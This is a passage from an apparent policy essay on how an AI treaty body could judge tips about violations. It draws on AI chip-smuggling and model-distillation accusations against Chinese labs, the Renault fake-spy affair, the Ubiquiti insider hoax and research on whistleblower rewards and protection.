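DeepSeek had already published a different account. Its research paper on an earlier model, V3, reported 2,788,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, Gregory Allen told a committee of the US House of Representatives. At his estimate of $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until the United States banned its export in October 2023, and Sherwood News concluded that DeepSeek had apparently bought its supply before then. Nvidia described DeepSeek's work as fully compliant with the export rules, according to Saleem's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough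 Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. Nvidia had an interest too, since it wanted to keep selling to China.

The paper contradicts Wang less than it seems to. With 50,000 chips of similar power, a company could have supplied 2,788,000 chip-hours in less than two and a half days. DeepSeek could therefore have described the training run accurately and still owned a large stock of other chips. Testing Wang's claim would require purchase records, visits to the data centres, or a supplier willing to talk.

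Nobody has settled the question in public. Sherwood News noted at the time that smugglers had brought H100s into China through intermediaries, but that there was no evidence DeepSeek was involved. In December 2025 an unverified report alleged that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, a later Nvidia design, and that intermediaries had set up phantom data centres abroad to obtain them. Nvidia called this far-fetched (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek*).

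The wider suspicion looks better founded now than it did then. *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that researchers have found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. But neither finding shows whether Wang was right, because Blackwell is a different chip from the H100 and a company can rent computing power abroad without smuggling chips.

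An AI treaty would make such claims more serious. Wang's figure is about 3,000 times the number of H100s that the draft by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep without monitoring. He did not say whether the chips were in one conspicuous building or spread over many sites, which would make the claim much harder to check.

### Accusations of copying

The largest dispute of 2026 is about distillation, training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. American companies accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission, by sending them huge numbers of questions through disguised accounts.

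In February Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI, in a memo to Congress, accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to get access to American models, Just Security reports. The memo also covered China's construction of power plants and the growth of ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI evidently used the accusation to support a wider case about competition with China.

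On 23 February Anthropic published a more detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than one per cent of the total.

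Anthropic said it had identified the companies with "high confidence" from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, help from industry partners who had seen the same behaviour. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans, and reported that nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

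Anthropic's accusations are much stronger than Wang's remark because they come with numbers, methods and separate grounds for each. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its reading. A match with someone's public profile is also weaker evidence than a payment record, since an impostor could copy the profile to frame a competitor. There is no sign that anyone did this here, and it would be expensive.

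Anthropic also had something to gain, because it supports American controls on chip exports and used its findings to argue for them. It argued that people had taken the rapid progress of Chinese companies as proof that the controls did not work, when much of that progress depended on copied abilities and advanced chips. Lichtenberg (2026) called the accusation an unexpected turn in a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Chinese replies have often concentrated on that question, which is separate from whether the exchanges took place.

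In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet seen, which it said ran from 22 April to 5 June (Uren, 2026). Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it went to press. A Chinese expert formerly at the AI company SenseTime told the paper that the Americans were trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

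The American government then took up the companies' complaints. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The same day Treasury Secretary Bessent said that sanctions could follow within weeks. Researchers objected that the government had shown no evidence about Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Even Greg Brockman, the president of Moonshot's competitor OpenAI, would not confirm the accusation (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

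On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. Anthropic had named three of them in February, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. How much evidence the advisory adds depends on whether the agencies used their own intelligence or relied on what American companies had told them. The Foreign Office's protest in 1924 added no evidence.

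China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry could be right that distillation is common and still be wrong about the fraudulent accounts.

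On 30 September, amid growing tension between Washington and Beijing over AI, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It had noticed unusual activity on 1 July and stopped it on 28 July, by which time about 15,000 users were involved. OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. It gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and told Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, that it was withholding more information "for security reasons".

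That may well be a good reason, since a company that explains how it recognises intruders helps them hide better next time. But, as with Chamberlain's secret evidence in 1927, outsiders can't tell from the refusal alone whether the evidence is strong, weak or missing.

By late October Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Neither Anthropic's figures nor the government's advisory measured how much of China's progress came from copying. Nobody has shown that any of these accusations, or Wang's, was fabricated. They remain allegations by interested parties, some of whom have supported their claims much better than others.

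### Credit for reporting a competitor

Governments sometimes reward companies for reporting each other. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, explained its approach on 18 April 2023 in a memorandum by Matthew Axelrod, then its head of enforcement (Baker McKenzie). If a company's tip about someone else's violation led to a successful enforcement action, the bureau would count it as "exceptional cooperation". The company could use the credit if it later broke the rules itself, even in an unrelated case (Cotoia). Cotoia regards the memorandum as a clarification of existing policy. Crowell & Moring (2023), a law firm, agrees that the credit for reporting others was a reminder, but says the bureau had newly decided to penalise companies consistently for concealing significant violations of their own.

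Because the policy gave credit only for tips that led to penalties, a company that invented a violation would gain nothing unless it also deceived the bureau into punishing the competitor. It would also risk prosecution, since lying to a federal agency is a crime. In this respect, credit is safer than paying informants before anyone has confirmed their information, a practice Renault came to regret in 2011. Credit also appeals to companies with violations of their own to hide, and these companies may know a good deal about how others evade the rules.

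But an investigation would hurt the competitor long before any verdict. Customers might hear about it, suppliers might hold back deliveries, and the competitor would have to pay lawyers. A company that mainly wanted these effects would not mind losing the credit. It would need only a tip good enough to start an investigation and honest enough to defend if the investigation found nothing.

### Why companies seldom need to invent anything

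A tip like that would normally consist of true or half-true material. Large companies have assets to lose in a competitor's lawsuit and answer to regulators, so forgery is a bad risk for them when a careful selection of facts might achieve the same result. Targeted Victory combined real concerns about TikTok with false rumours, and Anthropic used findings that may be entirely accurate to argue for a policy it already wanted. The Yili campaign was completely made up, but it began with a middle manager who, if Mengniu's account is right, wanted to earn a bonus.

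Companies also tend to speak through other people or in settings where an accusation is normal. Meta worked through consultants and local newspapers, OpenAI wrote to Congress, and Wang gave a television interview. A company that accused a competitor of breaking an AI treaty would probably have its lawyers send a file to a friendly ministry. The file might contain the competitor's electricity contracts, records of chip purchases and an expert's estimate of what those chips could train. Every page could be genuine and the conclusion still wrong, perhaps because the company left out contracts showing that the chips were for ordinary cloud customers.

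Forensic tests would find nothing wrong with such a file. The verifier would do better to ask the accused company for its own records and look for an innocent explanation, or to have an independent expert examine the accuser's data in confidence. The date would be as little help as it was with the disclosures about Iran.

A competitor could also supply an insider as a witness. AI companies often hire each other's engineers, so an accuser may already employ people who once worked in the building it wants inspected. Such a witness would pass any check of their employment history and could describe the rooms and shifts correctly. They might also be telling the truth, because engineers who leave a company are sometimes the first people free to talk about it. In the 2025 dispute over a Huawei model, the accuser was anonymous, and readers could not tell who they worked for. With a named witness,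 the verifier can at least ask who pays them now, who approached whom, and whether the accuser's lawyers helped write the statement.

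## Renault, 2011: false allegations made for payment

A company that accuses a competitor usually wants a regulator to act, but someone who sells accusations may only want to be paid. In January 2011 the French carmaker Renault dismissed three executives for allegedly selling company secrets. The evidence, which Renault had paid for, was false.

### The letter and the bank accounts

In August 2010 Renault received an anonymous letter denouncing Michel Balthazard, Bertrand Rochette and Matthieu Tenenbaum, who worked on its electric-car programme. Just Auto later reported that the writer called it "inadmissible" that people could use their position to take bribes.

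The supposed proof came from Dominique Gevrey, a Renault security officer who had worked in military intelligence. According to *Renault Apologizes for Executive Firings in Spy Case* (Diem, 2011), Gevrey told the company that a source he would not name could find the three men's foreign bank accounts. He later gave Renault the source's information, which described accounts in Switzerland and Liechtenstein that someone abroad was paying into by a complicated route.

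Renault sent the men home on 3 January 2011, although they insisted they were innocent. The company offered to let them leave discreetly and said it would otherwise file a complaint, which would bring in the police (*Unmasking Spies in the Corporation*, by Allard-Poesi and Laroche). They refused, and Renault fired them on 11 January. It said it had proof that they had received "funds from a foreign source" (Fox News, *Renault agent arrested accused of fake spy claim*). Two days later, it filed a criminal complaint.

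By then the story had spread beyond the company. On 6 January the industry minister, Éric Besson, said on the radio that the case amounted to "economic warfare" (DW's *Industrial espionage* (2011)). President Nicolas Sarkozy ordered an investigation into whether China was involved, which caused tension with Beijing, according to The Week's *Renault's spy 'fiasco' and 3 other corporate espionage scandals*. Whoever was selling the information probably had no interest in France's relations with China. But French politicians already suspected foreign spying on electric-car technology, so a story made up for money had diplomatic effects.

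### How the case collapsed

France's domestic intelligence service, the DCRI, found no evidence that the executives had received foreign money. It told the government that malicious whistleblowing and internal rivalries might be behind the affair. Its agents had become suspicious when Gevrey refused to name his source or cooperate (The Independent, *Renault security chief arrested over 'fake spy scandal' allegations*).

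That refusal was weak evidence by itself, since an honest officer would also want to protect an informant. More troubling, Renault did not know the name either. Its lawyer said only two security managers knew who the informant was, and that the company had asked them to tell the investigators. People following the case thought the informant was a private investigator whom Renault had reached through an employee of Geos, a security company (Gasgoo's *Renault bosses don't know informant's name*).

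On 14 March, after Swiss and Liechtenstein authorities had replied to French enquiries, the Paris prosecutor, Jean-Claude Marin, announced that the alleged bank accounts did not exist (City A.M.'s *Renault apologises to staff over false spy claims*). He said Renault was perhaps the victim of "possible confidence tricksters" (IndustryWeek's *Renault Apologizes to Managers Wrongly Sacked for Spying*). Police had just stopped Gevrey at Charles de Gaulle airport as he prepared to travel to Africa, and he now faced a preliminary charge of organised fraud.

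Marin said that Renault had paid €300,000 for its investigation and had bills for another €400,000 waiting. Investigators had been looking for foreign money in the executives' Swiss accounts, but instead learned of Renault's own money in a Swiss account linked to its security department. Gevrey's lawyer, Jean-Paul Baduel, said that his client was innocent and had told prosecutors about the money voluntarily. Baduel said it was there to pay the informant, "because the spy wants to be paid" (The Wall Street Journal's *Lawyer says Renault security agent has money in Swiss account*).

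Renault's chairman, Carlos Ghosn, apologised on national television the same day. The company agreed compensation with the three men and with Philippe Clogenson, whom it had dismissed in 2009 and now rehired. The chief operating officer, Patrick Pélata, stepped down in April.

The accounts were certainly false, and it is hard to see how anyone could honestly have found them. But the charge against Gevrey was not a verdict, and it did not rule out his defence that he had dealt with a real informant, who could have sold him made-up information. The letter's author may have sincerely suspected the three men, wanted to hurt them, or worked with whoever supplied the accounts. Tenenbaum's lawyer, Thibault de Montbrial, suspected a settling of scores inside Renault, with the security services at its centre. A false case can therefore start with one person's grudge and continue because someone else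 is making money from it.

### Why it lasted seven months

Two audits examined how Renault had handled the case between 17 August 2010 and 14 March 2011, and Renault (2011) published a summary in April. The security department had taken up the letter on its own initiative, and its director did not control the investigation. Renault's Compliance Committee had rules for such alerts, but nobody followed them until after the suspensions. Yet the board had received written assurance that the committee's procedures had applied to the letter since 30 August. The internal audit department should have handled a suspected fraud, but nobody referred the case to it.

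Secrecy was reasonable at first, because a company that suspects spies does not want to warn them. But it also left the accused unable to answer. Swiss banks would not have opened their records to Renault, which made invented accounts easy to sell. If Renault had told the executives which banks were named, they could have authorised those banks to say whether they were customers. This check would have taken almost no effort, but only the accused could have permitted it. Innocent men would probably have agreed at once, while guilty men might have refused or stalled.

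The source's anonymity also did damage, because it hid him from the people at Renault who were paying for his information and deciding what to do about it. Nobody outside the security department could ask how he had obtained the records or whether he had sold false ones before. The managers mainly responsible for the suspensions never critically reviewed the source or the department's very brief notes. Whistleblowers need to hide from the people they accuse, but a verifier could keep an informant's name from the accused state and still require that a few of the verifier's own staff know it.

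The letter had named suspects for free, and the paid source then supplied accounts, banks and a route for the alleged payments. An informant paid in instalments needs something new to sell each time and has little reason to report that there is nothing more to find. Renault's rules did not stop the company from paying more than €200,000 to little-known firms for unspecified services. The buyers may also have found the information harder to doubt after paying so much for it.

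Laroche and Théron (2016), in *Managers et espions. L'affaire Renault*, see organisational paranoia in the affair and a series of bad decisions fed by secrecy and lies. This explains much of the internal process, but Renault's public statements made the affair worse. For several weeks the company left no room for doubt, and anyone who wanted to reopen the question would have had to contradict the chairman. British ministers had been in much the same position over the Zinoviev letter.

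### Paper mills

People were selling false intelligence long before the Renault case. After the Second World War, émigrés in cities such as Vienna and Berlin sold Western intelligence services reports from networks of agents behind the Iron Curtain, many of whom did not exist. American officers called these businesses paper mills. Their owners took real names and places from newspapers, invented the rest, and often sold the same material to several services. In *Legacy of Ashes* (2007), the journalist Tim Weiner writes that Richard Helms, later director of the CIA, concluded that at least half the information in the agency's files on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe was false.

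Intelligence services learned to compare reports from different sellers, press for the identities of the agents behind them, and circulate "burn notices" warning of known fabricators. The notices helped because a paper mill depended on repeat business under one name. They would be much less useful to an AI treaty body that accepts anonymous messages, since a fabricator could return the next day under a different name.

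Near the end of the Second World War, an Italian writer, Virgilio Scattolini, sold American intelligence invented reports from inside the Vatican. One described a meeting between the American envoy to the Pope and the Japanese ambassador. The State Department exposed the fraud by asking the envoy, who had never met the ambassador. Sellers who must keep supplying new details will eventually mention someone the buyer can contact.

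### What a reward does to a liar

Rewards may encourage people to invent treaty violations, but without them some honest insiders would not report real ones, because reporting often ends their careers. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (2021), by the economists Paolo Buccirossi, Giovanni Immordino and Giancarlo Spagnolo, models this problem using the size of the reward, the penalty for a fraudulent report, and the mistakes courts make. Courts may have to judge first whether the accused company broke the law and then whether the whistleblower lied.

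A simplified example with invented numbers shows how rewards and penalties are connected. Suppose an engineer who reports her employer expects to lose $1 million in future pay and thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of winning a reward. She will report only if the reward is more than $2 million. A dishonest former employee has no job to lose. If a made-up report has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, a $2 million reward makes it worth $100,000 to him on average. If the authorities catch and punish one liar in four, the penalty must cost him more than $400,000 to deter him.

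Suppose retaliation gets worse, and the engineer expects to lose $2 million. The reward must double to bring her forward. That makes the lie worth $200,000, so the penalty must double too. This matches the economists' result that severe retaliation calls for larger rewards, which in turn call for tougher sanctions against fraudulent reports.

The reward scheme fails if courts cannot tell true reports from false ones. If both have the same chance of winning a reward and of bringing a penalty, the liar always does better because he has no career to lose. Any reward large enough to persuade the honest engineer to report is then more than enough to tempt him, and any penalty large enough to deter him would already have deterred her. The economists conclude that reward programmes are not viable where courts are imprecise, protection for whistleblowers is weak or sanctions for false reports are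 mild. They also note that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several American programmes.

An AI treaty might combine the worst of these conditions. An engineer who reported a secret government project could go to prison, so an adequate reward would be very large. The verifier would often have little technical evidence to tell her from an impostor. Nobody can punish an anonymous sender, and the draft by Scher and colleagues has no penalty for lying anyway. A treaty body that added rewards without changing anything else would invite false reports. It could reduce the danger by paying only after an inspection confirmed the violation.

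### What the American programmes show

Renault paid before anyone had checked the information and did not know whom it was paying. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, already pays whistleblowers only when their original information leads to successful enforcement and the sanctions exceed $1 million. They can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected (Debevoise, *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers*, 2026). Anonymous informants must act through a lawyer who knows their identity, and must identify themselves to the SEC before they can collect an award.

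These rules discourage expensive lies but not nuisance tips. In fiscal year 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 whistleblower tips, and more than 14,000 of them, about 38 a day, came from two people. Both may have been sincere, but someone had to sort all the tips and could easily have missed a valid one.

In its report to Congress for fiscal year 2025, the SEC also complained about frivolous claims for awards, which are a different problem from false tips. After a company pays a fine, people whose information had nothing to do with the case may apply for a share of it. The SEC awarded only $60 million that year, a steep fall that Debevoise partly attributes to closer scrutiny of claimants. Debevoise also notes that the current administration has reduced enforcement and given whistleblower awards less emphasis, so the fall doesn't show how many claims were bad.

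Flooding a treaty body with tips would be even easier if it had to accept anonymous ones. A state hiding a violation could send thousands of weak reports about its own laboratories, which would not have to deceive anyone, and hope that officials grew tired of the subject before an honest technician wrote in. Under the draft treaty, all these reports would go to Washington and Beijing unfiltered, which would at least give someone else a chance to find the real one.

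In 2024 the Justice Department began a pilot programme that offers informants a share of forfeited money. They must supply truthful information about misconduct that the government does not already know about, and they must not have taken part in the crime. As Debevoise points out, this encourages employees to go to the government before they tell their employer. The requirement for new information is meant to keep the government from paying for what it already knows, but an invented crime always meets it, and the person inventing it needs no time to investigate. Rewarding speed may also bring in honest reports from people who do not yet understand what they saw.

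In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward tips about smuggled AI chips, the part of this field closest to an AI treaty. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their tips led to. Like the bureau's existing credit for companies that report each other, the reward would depend on a penalty.

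### Profit from share prices

A faker can also make money without asking the recipient for any. On 10 November 2025 shares in Papa Johns, the American pizza chain, rose more than 18 per cent on a false report that a private equity firm had offered to buy the company. In *$PZZA Gate, Part 2*, Hunterbrook traced the earliest version it could find to BusinessMole, a website that posted it at 8:26 a.m. New York time, about an hour before the markets opened.

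Two hours later the story appeared on ABC Money, a British website that has no connection to the American broadcaster ABC News but uses nearly the same logo. The shares surged in the following hour. The financial magazine Barron's cited ABC Money and later corrected its article. The headline stayed for several hours on the Bloomberg terminals that professional traders use. Hunterbrook reported that day that the story was false. A source close to Papa Johns confirmed that it was false, and the shares lost most of their gains.

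Placing the story would have cost little. Hunterbrook found sellers offering an article on ABC Money for $150 to $180. Call options give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, and someone who had bought them on the Friday before could have sold them at Monday's peak for several times what they paid. Hunterbrook linked the sites to a network run from Dubai that sells article placements, but could not establish who wrote the story or who, if anyone, profited from it.

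A trader who faked a report that a listed AI company had broken a treaty could accept being exposed the same day. The lie would have to last only until the trader had cashed in bets that the company's shares would fall, whereas a spoiler needs it to last until a vote or a summit, and Renault's source needed it to last until the next invoice. The trader would send the report to the press, because a confidential treaty channel would not move the share price, and would probably do so just before the markets opened. Investigators who suspected such a hoax could ask stock exchanges who had placed unusual bets in the days before, which might identify the faker even if the document gave no leads.

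An unusual bet would not show that the report was false, because some investors look for real fraud, bet against the company and then publish what they found, using the profit to pay for the research. Hunterbrook has an affiliated investment fund that may trade on its reporting, though it said the fund held no position related to the Papa Johns article.

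## Ubiquiti, 2021: an employee who posed as a whistleblower

Nickolas Sharp, an engineer at Ubiquiti, hacked the company and then told a journalist that it had hidden how serious the hack was. Shares in Ubiquiti, an American maker of wireless networking equipment, fell by about 20 per cent in March 2021 after he made the claim.

### The theft and the story

Sharp joined Ubiquiti in August 2018 as a senior developer on nearly $250,000 a year. He administered the company's accounts with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider that hosted its databases. In December 2020, while he was interviewing for a job elsewhere, he used this access to download gigabytes of confidential data, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*. He changed how long the systems kept their logs and renamed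 session files to make his coworkers seem responsible.

Ubiquiti discovered the theft and put Sharp on the team repairing the damage. In January 2021 he sent the company a ransom note, posing as an outside attacker. He demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, to return the data and reveal a "backdoor" into its systems. Ubiquiti refused, and he published some of the stolen files.

Sharp had hidden his internet address with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another company's computers. But his home internet connection failed for a while during the download, which exposed his real address. The prosecutors said in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* that he had also bought the VPN through his own PayPal account. FBI agents searched his home in Oregon on 24 March 2021. He told them he had not used the VPN before the theft. When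 they showed him a record of the July 2020 purchase, he said someone else must have used his PayPal account.

The agents took his devices but did not arrest him. On 30 March Brian Krebs, an American journalist who covers computer crime, published an account of the breach from an anonymous insider who had helped respond to it. *Ubiquiti Teaches AWS Security and Crisis Comms Via Counterexample*, from Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud services, summarises the allegations of this source, "Adam". He said that hackers had gained full access to Ubiquiti's databases, and that the company had worded its notice to customers so that AWS seemed to be at fault. He also said that the company's lawyers had overruled staff who wanted to make every customer change their password, and that he had already tried to raise the alarm inside the company and with European authorities.

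Other outlets repeated the story. Security Boulevard's *Ubiquiti Accused of Lying to Help Stock Price* (2021) quoted the source as saying the breach was "catastrophically worse" than the company had admitted. Ubiquiti lost more than $4 billion in market value between 30 and 31 March. Prosecutors said Sharp also tried to get American and foreign regulators to investigate the company.

Prosecutors charged him on 1 December 2021, eight months after the story. Their documents call his employer only "Company-1", as SecurityWeek noted, but the press identified it at once. In February 2023 he pleaded guilty to damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. He asked the judge to spare him prison, saying the theft had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill". She rejected this explanation (Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023)),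 and on 10 May she sentenced him to six years and ordered him to pay about $1.6 million in restitution.

Krebs reported the charges the day after prosecutors announced them, but did not withdraw his story at that point. Ubiquiti sued him for defamation in March 2022, complaining that he had relied on a single source (SC Media). On 31 August 2022, seventeen months after the original article, Krebs published a correction (Krebs on Security, 2022). He confirmed that his only source was the man under indictment, said that he no longer believed him, apologised to Ubiquiti and removed the articles.

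### One false claim among true ones

The lie that prosecutors described was narrow. Sharp claimed that an unidentified hacker had broken in and taken control of Ubiquiti's AWS accounts, when he had done it himself with access the company had given him. But he did work at Ubiquiti and had helped respond to the breach, and the data really had been stolen.

The charge that Ubiquiti played down the breach had some merit. The company's notice of 11 January mentioned unauthorised access to systems "hosted by a third party cloud provider", which a casual reader could take to mean that the provider had failed. Last Week in AWS argued that the complaint was accurate whoever the thief was, since a company that does not know what an intruder did with such access has a very serious problem. The writer was a Ubiquiti customer and disliked the lawsuit against Krebs, but the wording of the notice supports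 this argument. In withdrawing everything, Krebs dropped a fair criticism of the company along with the false one.

Sharp would therefore have passed the usual checks on an informant. Ubiquiti's records would have confirmed his job, and its notice confirmed the breach. A second member of the response team could probably have confirmed the theft and the missing logs without knowing who was responsible. A faker with no access would have to invent all these details, and could get any of them wrong.

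Sharp had also helped create some of the evidence he cited. As Adam, he scoffed at Ubiquiti's statement that it had no sign of anyone reaching customer data, because the company had not kept the logs that would show it. The prosecutors say that he had altered the settings for keeping logs. An engineer at an AI company with Sharp's unusual access and nerve could go further by starting a forbidden training run and then reporting it. Inspectors would find a real violation, and the company would have to show that its managers had not ordered it.

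The FBI caught him using PayPal's records, which he could not edit. Nobody caught him by examining what he told Krebs. The agents were investigating the theft and already suspected him when the story appeared, but they had good reason to keep quiet until they could charge him. Within days, Ubiquiti hinted at the truth by saying it had "well-developed evidence" that the culprit knew its cloud systems intimately, according to The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company*. Readers who had just heard that the company was lying had little reason to believe this.

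The story's timing was a clue, but only a few people could have seen it. The exiles and governments that opposed the Iran deal made their disclosures around public events, while Sharp went to the press six days after a search that the public knew nothing about. A verifier could ask every insider whether they face an investigation or disciplinary action. Many honest insiders would say yes, because employers do investigate people who complain, so a "yes" alone would prove little, and a false "no" would be a better reason for suspicion.

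### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Most of the whistleblowers whom researchers have studied look very different from Sharp. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews and press reports to record details of the person, the organisation and the apparent motives. Whistleblowers like to seem unselfish, so Beri and Baker compared several people's accounts and left a motive blank when the evidence was weak.

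At least 26 of the 30 (87 per cent) seem to have acted at least partly for moral reasons. At least ten seem to have had a grudge, so at least six must have had both a grudge and a moral motive. At least 90 per cent worked for the organisation they accused, and only four (13 per cent) sought anonymity. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and 20 to 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly.

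None of this shows how often reports are false, because the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded. A faker who gets caught, as Sharp did, is unlikely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. Suppose two agencies each receive 1,000 reports, of which 900 are true at the first agency and 100 at the second. If researchers took 30 famous successes from each agency, they could find the same proportion of sincere employees in both samples. The 87 per cent is the share of successful reports that had moral motives, but a verifier needs to know how many reports from apparently sincere people are true. Apparent sincerity is also easy to fake.

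Beri and Baker acknowledge this limit and warn that the figure for anonymity, 13 per cent, is probably too low. Famous whistleblowers are mostly people whose names the public knows, so the figure is no reason to distrust an anonymous message.

Official statistics do not fill the gap. The SEC gave awards to only 47 whistleblowers in the year it received 25,000 tips, but a tip can be true and still be too vague, too minor or too late to earn an award. The US Labor Department's workplace safety agency dismissed 56 per cent of the whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, but some of those complaints must have been honest mistakes, or true but impossible to prove.

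Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. If false tips often led to fines, companies would have less reason to obey the rules, because they would expect to be fined either way. This is a good argument about regulators' penalties, but Ubiquiti's shareholders lost billions within two days, before any regulator could have reached a finding. False tips that fail can also make investigators slower to believe the next tip.

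### Protection and unfounded reports

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested that effect in a laboratory, where they could see which reports were true. They recruited 600 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, who played 30 rounds of a game in groups of four: an employer, an employee, a bystander and a prosecutor. The employer could gain 50 points by harming the bystander. The employee saw whether the employer had done so and could send a report to the prosecutor. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer was fined 60 points. At the end of the round the employer could dismiss the employee.

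The computer randomly made half of the employees so unproductive that the employer would profit from replacing them. Employers dismissed these employees almost every time they could. Unproductive employees therefore had a strong reason to file a report, true or false, if it would protect their jobs. The other employees had little to fear as long as they didn't file one.

Different groups played under different rules, and the table gives the results for three of them. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for unproductive employees and the second for productive ones.

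| Rule | Employees who reported real wrongdoing | Employees who reported an innocent employer | Reports that prosecutors investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection from dismissal | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% | 93% |
| Protection for anyone who reports | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% | 65% |
| Protection only if an investigation confirms the report | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% | 79% |

When any report brought protection, more employees reported real wrongdoing. But four in five unproductive employees also accused innocent employers, as did over a third of the productive ones, who seldom lost their jobs if they reported nothing. Ten of the productive employees made a false report every time. These ten were on average more averse to risk than those who never made one, so they may have treated a false accusation as insurance.

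The prosecutors' response fits their payoffs. A prosecutor lost 20 points by investigating an innocent employer, 20 by ignoring a guilty one and 10 by investigating a guilty one. If a share *p* of reports is true, a prosecutor loses 10*p* + 20(1 − *p*) points on average by investigating a report and 20*p* by ignoring it, so investigating is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. Without protection, 71 per cent of reports were true, just above that threshold. When every report brought protection, only 58 per cent were true. A prosecutor who cared only about points would then have ignored them all. In practice, about a third went uninvestigated.

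Automatic protection did not make employers behave better. Among employers with unproductive employees, 38 per cent did wrong when there was no protection and 39 per cent when every report brought it. Among those with productive employees, the share was 42 per cent without protection and 56 per cent with it, though this difference was not statistically significant. When only confirmed reports brought protection, most false accusations disappeared. Wrongdoing by employers with unproductive employees fell to 20 per cent, about half the level under automatic protection, but this was not significantly lower than with no protection.

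The percentages would not be the same at a real agency. Players earned about €21 each and risked no prosecution or lawsuit for a false report. False reports also looked exactly like true ones, whereas real investigators can weigh the details. But the players' position was similar to that of someone who expects to lose a job and sees that an accusation would prevent it.

The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues is closest to the rule that protected everyone who reported, since it protects people without waiting for an inspection, and the asylum it offers may be worth far more than a job. A treaty could instead withhold protection until inspectors confirmed the report, but Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend this for real workplaces, where confirmation can take years. They cite Heinisch, a German nurse who correctly reported her employer and lost her job. Several German courts refused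 to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights sided with her. Under the draft treaty, confirmation might never come, because the United States or China could veto the inspection.

### Grievances and dismissals

Sharp may have had a grudge. Darknet Diaries, a podcast about hacking, repeats rumours from online forums that he felt underpaid and that Ubiquiti's chief executive, Robert Pera, kept telling him to leave security problems alone. The podcast warns listeners not to rely on these rumours. If the rumours are true, he resented the company over its security, which was also the subject of his accusation. But an honest engineer whose warnings were ignored for months would be angry about that too.

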